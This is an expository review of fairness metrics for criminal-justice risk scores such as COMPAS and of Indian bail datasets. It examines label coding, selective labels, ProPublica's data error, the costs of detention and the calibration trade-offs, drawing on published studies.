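Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, adjust scores so that, within a chosen outcome class, their distribution is the same across groups, and try each class separately. They write that the labels "positive" and "negative" "do not carry any normative meaning" and are interchangeable. This is true mathematically, but their results show how much the choice of class can matter. In an invented lending dataset, the original model offered credit to 87 percent of the uncreditworthy applicants in the advantaged group. Balancing scores among uncreditworthy people cut this to 39 percent, while balancing scores among creditworthy people raised it to 92 percent.

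The choice of positive class made no difference on COMPAS when the groups compared were men and women. Both versions changed only the ratings of people with a score of 5, from high to low, which amounts to raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 for both sexes. COMPAS has only ten scores, and the correction was too mild to change anyone else's rating. This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, especially as Zafar and colleagues found a difference when they compared defendants by race.

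### Equality at one group's expense

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for corrections that make a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Flagging 318 more white defendants who had no new arrest is levelling down, since no Black defendant's rating changes. It still brings the equal opportunity difference to zero, just as it does when the rule stops flagging 384 Black defendants. In the extreme case, a correction treats everyone as badly as possible. When Mishler and colleagues corrected a model for a child-welfare hotline, the rule flagged every call once they counted a missed case as more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

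Corrections usually help one group and hurt the other. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods, each on 32 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and model. The five datasets included COMPAS, with "no recidivism" correctly coded as the favourable label. The table gives the results for three of the older methods, with adversarial training as the example of a correction made during training. A higher true positive rate here means that a larger share of the people who deserve the favourable prediction get it.

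| Method | Advantaged group's TPR fell | Disadvantaged group's TPR rose | Average change (advantaged / disadvantaged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds post-processing | 19 of 32 | 14 of 32 | −4.3 / +2.5 points |
| Adversarial training | 17 of 32 | 16 of 32 | −4.9 / +4.3 points |
| Reweighting | 20 of 32 | 18 of 32 | −5.8 / +5.5 points |

These figures pool all five datasets, so the effect on COMPAS alone could differ. Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum and contrast it with earlier findings on images and text, where corrections often made every group worse off. With post-processing, though, the advantaged group lost considerably more than the disadvantaged group gained.

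They also tried applying a recent method, MirrorFair, only to the disadvantaged group and leaving everyone else's predictions alone. Compared with applying it to everyone, this gave the advantaged group a higher true positive rate in 16 of the 32 tasks and made almost no difference to the disadvantaged group. Accuracy was unchanged in 28 tasks. Yet the equal opportunity gap was significantly larger in seven tasks and smaller in only two, so the metric favoured the version that took more from the advantaged group. (In recidivism data, a more lenient model will also miss more people who reoffend, which is a cost to others.)

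A similar problem has appeared outside the laboratory. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to deliver ads more evenly across groups. The system improved the settlement's compliance measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement did not require the total number of people reached to stay the same.

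Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate that every group must reach, instead of requiring equal rates. For Broward County, the minimum could be that 76.5 percent of people with no new arrest in each group get a low-risk rating, which is the rate white defendants already have. Flagging more white defendants would break this rule, so the only way to meet it is to unflag Black defendants.

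A minimum rate is meant to prevent levelling down, but with the labels swapped it would require levelling down. If reoffending is the positive class, the equivalent rule requires the model to flag at least 72.0 percent of reoffenders in each group. Unflagging Black defendants would then break the rule, and the model could meet it only by flagging more white defendants, including the 471 who had no new arrest.

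## What the label records: rearrest, return to prison or a judge's decision

Even with the labels the right way round, a correction on the COMPAS data equalises ratings among people who have no new arrest on record. Some of them may have committed crimes that the police never discovered, and some people with a new arrest may have done nothing wrong. Other datasets record only whether a judge granted bail, not how the defendant behaved. Each kind of label puts different people in the class that merits the favourable outcome, so the meaning of an equal opportunity figure can depend on which label the dataset uses.

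A court would most like to know what a defendant would do if released, but nobody can observe that for every defendant. Recidivism datasets instead use something the authorities recorded as the label, such as a new arrest in ProPublica's file or, apparently, a return to prison in the "bail" graph dataset. Datasets of court judgments use the judge's decision.

| Label | Who counts as deserving | What equal opportunity compares across groups |
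|---|---|---|
| Conduct | people who would comply if released | how often the model rates them low-risk |
| Official record | people with no new arrest or return to prison | how often the model rates them low-risk, including any who offended undetected |
| Judge's decision | people whom a judge granted bail | how often the model predicts the grant |

### Arrests as a measure of crime

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines what pretrial datasets measure. Under American case law, courts may detain someone before trial for only a few reasons, chiefly to prevent flight and violent crime. The datasets instead record missed hearings and new arrests. In surveys, people attribute missed hearings to scheduling, work and transport problems, which are more common among poorer defendants. A defendant who attends nine hearings and misses the tenth because the bus was late gets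 the same label as one who leaves the state.

Arrests have a similar problem, because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Some researchers use only arrests for violent crime, hoping they are less biased. But Bao and colleagues cite a finding by Fogliato and colleagues that arrest rates for violent offences still varied with features of the offence, including race. A return to prison is an even less direct measure of conduct, since people on parole can be sent back for breaking a technical condition, and closer supervision uncovers more breaches.

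Unequal policing can make a benchmark show an equal opportunity gap that the model does not have. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people who commit a crime after release and 100 who do not. In both groups, a model rates 80 of the law-abiding people and 40 of the offenders as low-risk. The police arrest 60 of the offenders in A and 40 in B, independently of the model's ratings.

| | Group A | Group B |
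|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding people rated low-risk | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| People with no new arrest | 140 | 160 |
| Of these, rated low-risk | 96 (68.6%) | 104 (65.0%) |
| People with a new arrest, flagged | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The researcher would report a 3.6-point advantage for A, the more heavily policed group, although the model treats law-abiding people in both groups alike. B's figure is lower because its "no new arrest" class contains more undetected offenders, most of whom the model flagged. The detection rate in the last row is correct because the people arrested are a fair sample of the offenders. Here, the bad data distorts the swapped measure less than the correctly coded one, though the swapped measure is still calculated on the wrong people.

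That advantage disappears if the police also arrest innocent people, or if arrests follow the same pattern as the ratings. The second is likely, because risk tools use past arrests as an input. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that little could be inferred from a Black man's three past arrests there except that he had been living in the city. If police keep arresting people in the same places for trivial things, those arrests raise both a person's score and their chance of another arrest, and the score will look more accurate than it is.

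Some studies add people's own reports of offending to the official record, which makes the measure more accurate. ProPublica's file contains no such reports.

### The cut-off error in ProPublica's file

The COMPAS label also has a fault unrelated to policing. ProPublica collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. Barenstein found that ProPublica correctly dropped these late entrants if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. The two-year file therefore wrongly includes 998 people, all with a new arrest. Removing them lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

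| All defendants | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Two-year recidivism rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Miss rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Flagged people who had a new arrest | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| Unflagged people who had no new arrest | 68.8% | 76.1% |

Removing the wrongly kept people does not change the false positive rate. It barely changes the miss rate, because COMPAS had flagged 62 percent of them and 63 percent of the other reoffenders. The predictive values, in the last two rows, change a lot because they depend on how common reoffending is.

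ProPublica's best-known finding, the racial gap in error rates, therefore remains after the correction. But the correction weakens the figures most often cited in COMPAS's defence. The share of flagged people who had a new arrest falls from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants. A flag is thus weaker evidence of a new arrest than it seemed, and the difference between the groups is slightly larger. Barenstein points out that Northpointe used the faulty files in its own reply to ProPublica without noticing the problem.

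Barenstein thinks the error may have limited practical importance, since Northpointe probably did not make the same mistake when it built the score. The error matters more to researchers who train new models on the file, because those models will overestimate how common reoffending was.

Even with the cut-off corrected, the label does not quite fit a pretrial decision. Bao and colleagues note that the two-year window includes arrests after the original case had closed. If a court settles a case in four months and the police arrest the defendant again in month 20, the file records a failure, although no decision about pretrial release could have prevented the second arrest.

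### The judge's decision as the label

When the label is a grant of bail, the true positive rate used for equal opportunity covers only people whom judges chose to release. The label's advantage is that bail is plainly favourable to the defendant, so coding it as 1 correctly marks the favourable outcome as positive.

Suppose that each of two groups contains 100 people who would comply if released. Judges release 90 of them in the first group and 60 in the second, and refuse bail to everyone who would not comply. A model that copies the judges exactly predicts release for everyone they released, so its true positive rate is 100 percent in both groups and it satisfies equal opportunity. But a court that followed the model would release 90 percent of compliant people in the first group and 60 percent in the second. The 40 compliant people whom judges refused in the second group are labelled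 negative, so the model's refusals count as correct predictions.

The example assumes that the model can copy the judges' refusals, which it may not be able to do. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) study a decision-maker who wrongly rejects a fixed fraction of the qualified people in a disadvantaged group, whatever their scores. They prove that a model trained to have equal true positive rates on those decisions will also have equal true positive rates among the people who are truly qualified. In the example, if the judges' 40 refusals had nothing to do with the defendants' scores, the 60 people they released are a random sample of the 100 compliant defendants, so a model that favours half of the 60 will also favour about half of the 100.

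This kind of error distorts false positive rates, so it makes tests of equal false positive rates and equalized odds unreliable. Suppose the second group also contains 100 people who would not comply, and the model favours 50 percent of the compliant people and 10 percent of the others. The judges refuse release to 140 people, 40 of whom would have complied, and the model favours 30 of the 140. Its false positive rate therefore appears to be 21 percent when it is really 10 percent. Liao and Naghizadeh confirmed the pattern on credit and income data, but not on bail data.

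For bail, then, it matters a lot whether judges' mistakes are systematic or haphazard. There is some evidence of haphazard decisions in India. Supreme Court Observer's *Court Data*, which covers the country's Supreme Court bail orders from 2024 and 2025, describes grants and denials on nearly identical grounds. Surendranath and Andrew (2024), in *Confused Purposes and Inconsistent Adjudication*, make a similar complaint about courts in Delhi. But even an unpredictable judge can refuse one group more often because of something in a model's input data, such as the charge or the neighbourhood, and the model will then learn at least part of that pattern.

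### What studies of Indian bail judgments measure

Researchers have built several datasets from Indian bail judgments. *IBPS* (Srivastava, Raj and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest one covered here, with 150,430 judgments from five High Courts, to train a language model to predict and explain each outcome. The dataset's 13 main variables include the defendant's age, health and criminal history, but none records whether the defendant left jail, came back to court or went on to commit a crime. The model's accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts judges' decisions.

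These data contain a real case like the 90-and-60 example. Courts granted bail to 84.1 percent of applicants aged 65 or over and to 67.7 percent of those aged 18 to 30. A model that reproduced every decision would have a true positive rate of 100 percent for both age groups. It would therefore fully satisfy equal opportunity computed on grants, whether older applicants are safer to release or judges are too hard on younger ones.

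The meaning of 1 also changes within the dataset. For ordinary applications, Srivastava and colleagues define y = 1 as "bail granted". When someone asks the court to cancel existing bail, y = 1 means "bail cancelled", which is bad for the defendant. These cases make up 1 percent of the total, and courts cancelled bail in 39 percent of them, so roughly 590 people, or about 0.5 percent of the positive class, are labelled 1 for a bad outcome. The error in a pooled figure would be tiny, but in a separate analysis of cancellation cases, every label would be the wrong way round for equal opportunity.

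Deshmukh and Kamble (2025), in *IndianBailJudgments-1200*, avoid this problem in a much smaller dataset. They label a case "Rejected" if the court cancels bail and "Granted" if it leaves bail in place, so "Granted" is always the favourable outcome for the accused. This matters more in their data because about 10 percent of the 1,200 cases concern cancellation. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the judgments, and people with legal training checked 150 of them and found the labels largely accurate. The dataset has a field for suspected bias by caste, gender or identity, but none for release or later conduct.

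A correctly coded grant of bail gets a 1 regardless of the type of bail or how long after arrest it was granted. More than half of the cases in Srivastava and colleagues' data concern anticipatory bail, which a person seeks before arrest to stay out of custody. Others concern people already in jail. Where the records give both dates, the median time between arrest and judgment was 100 days and the longest was more than 17 years.

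In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) test for bias without deciding who deserved bail. They trained a decision tree on keywords from the facts and arguments of 10,000 Hindi-language cases from Uttar Pradesh. The court had granted bail in 36 percent of these cases. They then swapped Hindu and Muslim names and measured how much the predicted probability of denial changed.

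| Type of case | Gap after changing the name |
|---|---|
| Theft | 0.48 |
| Dowry | 0.38 |
| Murder | 0.071 |
| Drugs | 0.054 |
| Overall | 0.237 |

Girhepuje and colleagues describe this as a test of demographic parity, though it compares two versions of the same case rather than two groups of defendants. The direction of the bias depended on the crime. In murder cases where the tree predicted that bail would be denied, inserting a Hindu name changed the prediction to a grant 69 times, and inserting a Muslim name did so 53 times. In dowry cases where it predicted a grant, Hindu names changed the prediction to a denial 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. They stress that the results show what the model learned and do not establish bias in the courts.

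A name-swap test works whatever the label records, because only the name changes and the facts of the case stay the same. It can't detect bias that doesn't depend on the name. For example, if judges were harsher towards people from a certain district, a model could learn to use the district and would still pass the test.

### Bail without release

A defendant who is granted money bail but cannot pay it stays in jail. Bao and colleagues therefore object to papers that call a grant of bail the positive decision, since this would count pretrial jail as a positive outcome for those defendants.

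Indian courts often require a surety, a person who guarantees that the defendant will return to court and may have to pay otherwise. A poor defendant may know nobody who qualifies. In November 2026, the Supreme Court ordered Uttar Pradesh to identify prisoners who had been granted bail but remained in custody because they could not meet the conditions, according to IANS's *SC asks UP to ensure release of under-trials granted bail* (2026). An earlier count by India's legal aid authority found about 5,000 such prisoners, of whom 1,417 had since left jail, according to ThePrint's *5,000 undertrial prisoners were in jails despite being granted bail, 1,417 released*.

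Another set of figures, from India, gives a rough idea of the gap between bail grants and releases. Committees there review the cases of prisoners awaiting trial and recommend some for release. Newslaundry's *In India less than half of undertrial prisoners identified for release* (2024) reports that one round of reviews led to 12,395 bail applications and that courts granted 74 percent of them, or about 9,170. Only 7,421 prisoners were released. An obvious explanation for some of the difference is that prisoners could not find a surety, but paperwork and delay could also explain part of it.

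If one group is poorer than another, the gap between bail grants and releases will be wider in the poorer group. Suppose judges grant bail to 80 of 100 compliant people in each group, but 76 can meet the terms in the richer group and only 48 in the poorer one. A model could predict every grant correctly, even though 76 percent of compliant people went home in one group and 48 percent in the other. To detect this difference, a researcher needs a column showing whether each person was actually released. The terms of bail would also help, because a court can lower the amount or accept a personal promise once it knows that money is keeping someone in jail.

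### Missing outcomes for people in jail

Judges' decisions also affect datasets that record conduct. Bao and colleagues, citing Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), note that a researcher can see whether someone is arrested again only if that person is not in jail. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels because they exist only for people whom a judge released.

Selective labels can distort both error rates. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people who would be arrested again if released and 100 who would not. In each group, the same score flags 70 of those who would be arrested again and 30 of those who would not. Judges release everyone who isn't flagged, and they detain half of the flagged people in A but a tenth of those in B.

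The researcher can then leave out the detained people or code them 0 because the file shows no new arrest. Coding them 0 can happen by accident.

| | No new arrest, rated low-risk (A / B) | Equal opportunity difference (A − B) | New arrest, not flagged (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If judges released everyone | 70.0% / 70.0% | 0 | 30.0% / 30.0% |
| Detained people left out | 82.4% / 72.2% | +10.2 points | 46.2% / 32.3% |
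| Detained people coded as "no new arrest" | 51.9% / 65.4% | −13.6 points | 46.2% / 32.3% |

The score treats the two groups identically, but the last two rows each show a gap between them. Group A looks favoured when detained people are missing, because judges have removed many of its flagged but harmless members from the data. It looks badly treated when detained people count as successes, because its "no new arrest" class then includes people who had no opportunity to be arrested. The miss rate rises in both cases because the score had flagged everyone the judges detained.

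Leaving out detained people can bias either rate, because courts use these scores to help decide whom to detain. Neither rate would be biased if detention were unrelated to the score among people who would behave in the same way. Judges also act on things that no dataset records, such as what a defendant says at the hearing, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

ProPublica included people with no new arrest only if they had spent two years outside jail and prison, so its method is closest to leaving people out. The effect in Broward County is hard to judge. Mishler and colleagues estimated the false positive rates COMPAS would have had if courts had released everyone, and their estimates are within two percentage points of ProPublica's rates for both racial groups. This is mildly reassuring, but the estimates cover a somewhat different set of defendants and rest on a strong assumption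 about who stayed in jail.

After conviction, the size of the problem depends on how much of the follow-up period a person spends incarcerated. In *WCLD*, Ash, Goel and colleagues compiled about 1.5 million criminal cases from Wisconsin and set out to record whether each person committed a new crime within two years of judgment. They describe three people who serve one year, 22 months and two years, which leaves them one year, two months and no time in which to reoffend. Counting the two years from the end of the sentence would not solve this, because people often serve more or less time than the court imposed and the researchers had no record of actual release dates.

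As a compromise, Ash and colleagues treat the outcome as missing if someone's sentence is longer than 180 days, even when the records show no new offence. They say there is no agreed way to handle the problem. They also point out that a sentence may change how likely a person is to reoffend, so the label partly reflects what the court did to the defendant.

### COMPAS as a benchmark

Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a generic benchmark for new fairness methods. They object to the faults in the data and to how papers use it. Researchers who propose a method usually need a dataset only to show that the method outperforms others, and they sometimes add one during the week a conference allows for answering reviewers, which leaves them little time to find out what the columns mean.

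One of their examples is the swapped label, which one of them had noticed several times while reviewing manuscripts for leading machine learning conferences. This is the most direct testimony that the mistake recurs, and it covers unpublished papers that a survey of the literature would miss. It does not show how common the mistake is, or how many of those manuscripts were published uncorrected.

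Bao and colleagues recommend that researchers work with people who know how the courts operate, rather than abandon criminal justice data altogether. They suggest that reviewers ask for a well-designed simulation when a paper needs only a test case. A simulation lets researchers set conduct, arrests and detention separately and check a metric against the truth.

Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge such criticism but keep COMPAS in their experiments so that readers can compare the results. Their method builds on a well-known argument by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that several fairness criteria conflict, and they say this argument rests on the COMPAS case. They concede that the true outcome is "always a difficult and controversial matter", but reply that anyone checking the quality of a risk score needs outcome data, whatever the method.

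The second point is right, and it applies to critics of COMPAS as much as to its defenders, since ProPublica could not have found unequal error rates without the arrest records. Comparability is a weaker defence. It justifies testing whether a new method behaves differently from earlier ones on old data, where it hardly matters whether the data describe defendants. It does not justify claiming that the method would make courts fairer. Bao and colleagues also see comparability as part of the problem, because reviewers expect the usual dataset and so each new paper repeats the flaws of the last.

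A larger dataset helps with some of this. In Ash and colleagues' Wisconsin data, the racial gap in false positive rates fell from 8 percentage points for the earliest models to under 2 for the latest, while the models' overall ability to rank people by risk stayed about the same. A method tested only on Broward County data from 2013 and 2014 could therefore look much more or less useful than it would elsewhere. But the Wisconsin label still comes from court records, and Ash and colleagues warn that more data may never remove the biases in those records.

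## Who gains and who loses under each reading

An error in a risk score matters because of how a court acts on the score. If judges treat a flag as a reason to hold someone in jail until the case ends, the four cells of the confusion table have roughly these consequences.

| Cell | For the defendant | For possible victims and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, no new arrest | goes home and can keep a job | no crime to prevent and no jail bill |
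| Flagged, no new arrest (Borden) | may lose liberty, work and housing | pay for a jail bed that prevents nothing |
| Not flagged, new arrest (Prater) | goes home, but later faces new charges | someone may lose property or get hurt |
| Flagged, new arrest | may lose liberty, work and housing | safer while the person is in jail |

Almost nobody gains in Borden's cell. In Prater's, the defendant keeps his freedom and other people are harmed. Dobbie and Yang's *The US Pretrial System* (2021), a review of the economic research, reports that among felony defendants released in the 75 largest US counties in 2009, police rearrested 16 percent within a year, about half of them for felonies.

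The last row describes what a flag could achieve, which did not always happen. The true positives in ProPublica's file were out of jail when police arrested them again, so flagging them had not prevented the new arrests.

### What detention does

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) estimated the effect of detention by using the way courts in Philadelphia and Miami assign defendants to bail judges, which is roughly at random. Some judges are stricter than others, so whether a borderline defendant stays in jail depends partly on which judge they happen to get. Simply comparing detained defendants with released ones would not show the effect of detention, because judges try to detain the riskier people. They studied more than 420,000 defendants and linked their court records to tax data.

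| Outcome | Effect of detention (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Found guilty | +14.0 |
| Pleaded guilty | +10.8 |
| In formal employment three to four years later | −9.4 |
| Missed a court date | −15.6 |
| Arrested again before the case ended | −18.9 |
| Arrested again after the case ended | +12.1 |

The figure for guilty pleas comes from the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018), and the others from Dobbie and Yang. Pleas account for most of the rise in convictions. Prosecutors routinely offer people in jail on minor charges "time served" or probation in return for a guilty plea, so pleading guilty can be the quickest way home (*The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, 2017). Evidence from Chile fits this explanation. A 2016 reform there let prosecutors negotiate with people accused of robbery. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on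 Sentencing Outcomes* (2025) estimates that the reform increased the effect of detention on convictions by 29 points in robbery cases but did not change it for other crimes.

The two arrest figures should not be subtracted from each other, since police can arrest the same person in both periods. Across both periods, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found no net effect on crime. They suggest that people who lose their jobs because of detention may be more likely to offend later.

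Three days in jail cost a borderline defendant about $29,000 in earnings and benefits over a working life, according to *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021). The estimate is noisy, but the loss is large for people whose average income was $4,524 a year. Families lose too, because more than half of the people in pretrial detention have children under 18.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang also made a partial cost-benefit calculation, covering jail, the search for people who miss court, crime and lost work. They estimated the net social cost of detaining a typical borderline defendant at $55,143 to $99,124. The estimate leaves out any deterrent effect on other people, which would lower it, and the loss of freedom, which would raise it.

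All these estimates concern defendants about whom judges disagree, roughly 13 percent of the sample. These defendants face misdemeanour and nonviolent charges more often than others, so the results are a poor guide to someone accused of a violent felony whom every judge would detain. But a risk score is most likely to affect the decision in these borderline cases.

A newer study of three jail systems in two states (Labrecque, 2025) also found that a week or more in detention raised the odds of conviction, in this case by 36 percent. Odds are not probabilities. If half of similar defendants would otherwise be convicted, this increase would bring the share to about 58 percent. The odds of missing court or being arrested rose by roughly 50 percent.

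That last result seems to contradict the fall in missed court dates shown in the table. The two results probably differ because people who stay in jail until their case ends can't miss a hearing, while those released after a week or two still have hearings to attend, perhaps after losing their job or home.

Some people also lose time in jail before trial without ever being convicted. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, judges granted 60 percent of prosecutors' requests to detain someone before trial, according to APPR's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices*. In 43 percent of those cases, prosecutors declined to pursue the case or it ended in dismissal. In 37 percent, prosecutors dropped the charges only after the person had spent time in jail, with a median of 120 days. A dropped case doesn't prove that the person was innocent.

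### From a flag to a jail cell

Courts generally cannot require judges to follow a tool's recommendation, and judges often depart from it. This is partly why the tools have done little to reduce money bail or detention. A difference in how often groups are flagged therefore does not lead to an equally large difference in how often they are detained.

If judges ignored the score, its errors would harm nobody. Suppose instead that Broward County judges had detained 60 percent of flagged defendants and 20 percent of the others, regardless of race. Among people with no new arrest, they would have detained about 38 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants. The 21-point gap in flags would have led to a gap of about 9 points in detention. In general, if judges treat the groups alike, the gap in detention equals the gap in flags multiplied by the difference in detention rates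 between flagged and unflagged defendants.

Judges may not treat the groups alike, however. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used the same random assignment of defendants to lenient and strict judges, this time in Miami and Philadelphia. Releasing a borderline white defendant raised the probability of a new arrest before the case ended by 24.6 percentage points. For a borderline Black defendant the increase was 4.9 points, which could be due to chance. The two figures would be similar if judges held everyone to the same standard, so these judges apparently accepted more risk from white defendants. The researchers attribute this mainly to exaggerated stereotypes about risk, and found less bias among experienced judges. A court could therefore detain harmless Black defendants more often than harmless white defendants even if its risk score met equal opportunity exactly.

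A flag can also lead to money bail or supervision, which burden the defendant, and it is unclear how much they protect anyone. According to Dobbie and Yang, Ouss and Stevenson found no significant increase in missed hearings or new crime among the people released when Philadelphia sharply reduced its use of money bail without changing the overall release rate.

### Liberty and protection

The case for comparing people who would not reoffend starts from the presumption of innocence. If a detained person would neither have fled nor harmed anyone, the usual grounds for detention do not apply, and the person loses their liberty for nothing. Zehlike and colleagues write that it would be "highly unfair" for a Black person to be more likely to be detained than a white person when neither would offend if released. This comparison is the equal opportunity criterion, with a low-risk rating as the favourable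 outcome.

People who would reoffend also have a claim to liberty, since no court has convicted them of the current charge and they have not yet committed the next offence. Long thinks it plausible that detaining even these people violates their rights. But their claim can be weighed against the offences that detaining them would prevent.

The other comparison, among people who do reoffend, is about their victims. COMPAS missed white reoffenders more often than Black ones. If people mostly offend near where they live, and neighbourhoods are segregated, a tool that misses more reoffenders of one race leaves their neighbours less protected. A city could reasonably want its tool to detect reoffending equally well everywhere. That would protect residents equally, but a defendant whom the tool correctly flags gains no opportunity.

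Equal detection rates also do not guarantee equal protection. Suppose a tool caught 70 percent of reoffenders in each racial group in Broward County, where 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. It would miss about 15 reoffenders per 100 Black defendants and 12 per 100 white defendants. Residents care how many dangerous people a court releases near them, which the detection rate alone does not show. If detention mostly delays crime until after a case ends, as the evidence for borderline defendants suggests, then detaining even a correctly flagged defendant protects people only temporarily.

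People also disagree about whose interests may count. Long sets out three views of what could justify different cut-offs for different groups. On the first, only effects on defendants count. On the second, effects on other people count too, which has awkward consequences. For example, a court might more readily detain someone irritating because fewer people would miss them. The third counts effects on other people only if those people belong to the defendant's own group. Anyone who compares detection rates for the sake of victims rejects the first view.

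### When a flag brings help

A court or city can also use a prediction of reoffending to decide whom to help. *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (Rodolfa, 2020) describes a programme that looks for people likely to return to the criminal justice system and arranges social services for them. A high-risk rating is a favourable outcome in this programme because it can lead to these services, sometimes with diversion, a stayed sentence or a conditional plea agreement instead of ordinary sentencing.

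Aequitas, a toolkit for checking models for bias, bases its advice on whether the action that follows a prediction will help or hurt people. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) call these two kinds of action assistive and punitive. They found that early users struggled to choose among so many measures of bias, so they drew up a "fairness tree" that asks which kind of action will follow, among other questions.

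For punitive actions, they recommend comparing rates of wrong flags, using either the false positive rate or the false discovery rate (the share of flagged people who do not reoffend). For assistive actions, they recommend comparing rates of missed people, using either the false negative rate or the false omission rate (the share of unflagged people who do reoffend).

| | Detention before trial | Support programme |
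|---|---|---|
| A flag brings | jail or heavier conditions | services |
| Strongest claim to the favourable outcome | people who would not reoffend | people who would reoffend without help |
| Errors to compare | wrong flags | missed people |
| Class to code as 1 for equal opportunity | no new arrest | new arrest |

A county could run a support programme and a detention programme from the same column of arrests, but the two would need opposite codings. In the support programme, equal opportunity has its intended meaning when reoffending is coded as the positive class. "Correcting" that coding to match the detention programme would create a swapped label.

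Saleiro and colleagues tested their advice with a large American city that wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend within six months. Their model chose 150 people from about 400,000 who had repeated contact with the justice system, and 73 percent of those chosen reoffended. The figure was 43 percent for the city's existing method and would have been 4.4 percent for random selection.

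They set aside the measures of wrong flags because the flags brought help, and they argued that help does not hurt someone who turns out not to need it. That is true of the person who gets the help, but there were only 150 places, and the 40 or so that went to people who did not reoffend were unavailable to others.

They also rejected the false negative rate, since 150 places could reach hardly any of the people in need, and used the false omission rate instead. It was 5.6 percent for African Americans and 3.5 percent for white people, which they counted as bias against African Americans. This choice of metric is questionable because the model selected only 0.055 percent of the African Americans and 0.028 percent of the white people. With almost everyone unflagged, each group's false omission rate was practically the same as its overall rate of reoffending, and no choice of 150 people could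 have made the two rates equal.

Equal opportunity, with reoffending as the positive class, gives a different result. If the flags were equally accurate in both groups, the programme reached about 0.7 percent of the African Americans who would reoffend and 0.6 percent of the white people who would. These are rough estimates based on rounded numbers, but they suggest that African Americans in need of help were, if anything, slightly more likely to get it.

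Whether a flag helps a defendant sometimes depends on what would have happened without it. Drug treatment as a condition of release is better than jail, but a defendant who would otherwise have gone home without conditions may see it as a burden, especially if missing a session could send them back to jail. Some help doesn't require a risk score. Text messages about court dates are cheap and greatly reduce missed appearances, according to research that Dobbie and Yang cite, so a court could send them to everyone.

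### The calibration defence

Defenders of COMPAS dispute the assumption made so far that unequal error rates are unfair to someone. They point out that its scores are roughly calibrated by race, meaning that a given score corresponds to about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants. A judge can therefore read an 8 the same way whatever the defendant's race.

Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, showed that calibration conflicts with equal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates. Zehlike and colleagues give a short proof of the second result, which concerns average scores. Let a score run from 0 to 1 and estimate the probability of reoffending. In each group, let b be the share who reoffend, x the average score of people who do not, and y the average score of people who do. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole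 group must equal b:

x(1 − b) + yb = b

and rearranging gives

x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b)

If x and y are each the same in both groups, the left side is too, so b must be the same. The exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0, y is 1 and the fraction is undefined. Without perfect prediction, groups with different rates of reoffending cannot have both calibrated scores and equal average scores within each class.

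This theorem does not rule out equal opportunity, which requires equality in only one class. Suppose 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B reoffend. A calibrated score could have either of these sets of averages.

| Class with equal average scores | Average among people who do not reoffend (A / B) | Average among people who reoffend (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| People who do not reoffend | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.55 |
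| People who reoffend | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.70 |

The choice of class determines who bears the remaining inequality. In the first row, reoffenders in B get lower scores than reoffenders in A, so the score is more likely to miss them. In the second row, which a researcher with swapped labels would aim for, harmless people in A get higher scores than harmless people in B. The first row also requires the score to separate the two classes less well in B, and Zehlike and colleagues cite work showing that reaching such a compromise amounts to making some predictions at random.

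### Arguments against equal false positive rates

Long goes further and argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. On Long's view, a fair procedure gives each person's interests their proper weight, and it does this through the cut-off. Let h be the harm of detaining someone who would not reoffend, and m the harm of releasing someone who would, each compared with the right decision. For a person whose chance of reoffending is p, detention does less expected harm than release when

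p > h / (h + m)

If a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release, the cut-off for detention is 75 percent. If detention only delays crime, a wrongful release is much less bad than a wrongful detention, and the cut-off approaches 100 percent. Different cut-offs for two groups are fair if detention does more harm in one of them, which Long thinks may be true of Black defendants. But a difference in how often the groups reoffend does not justify different cut-offs.

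Long's main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly, so 80 percent of the Bs are correct in both sections. But 10 percent of the students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40 percent in section 2. Filbert, one of those four students in section 2, complains that the teacher was unfair to his section. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper by the same standard there.

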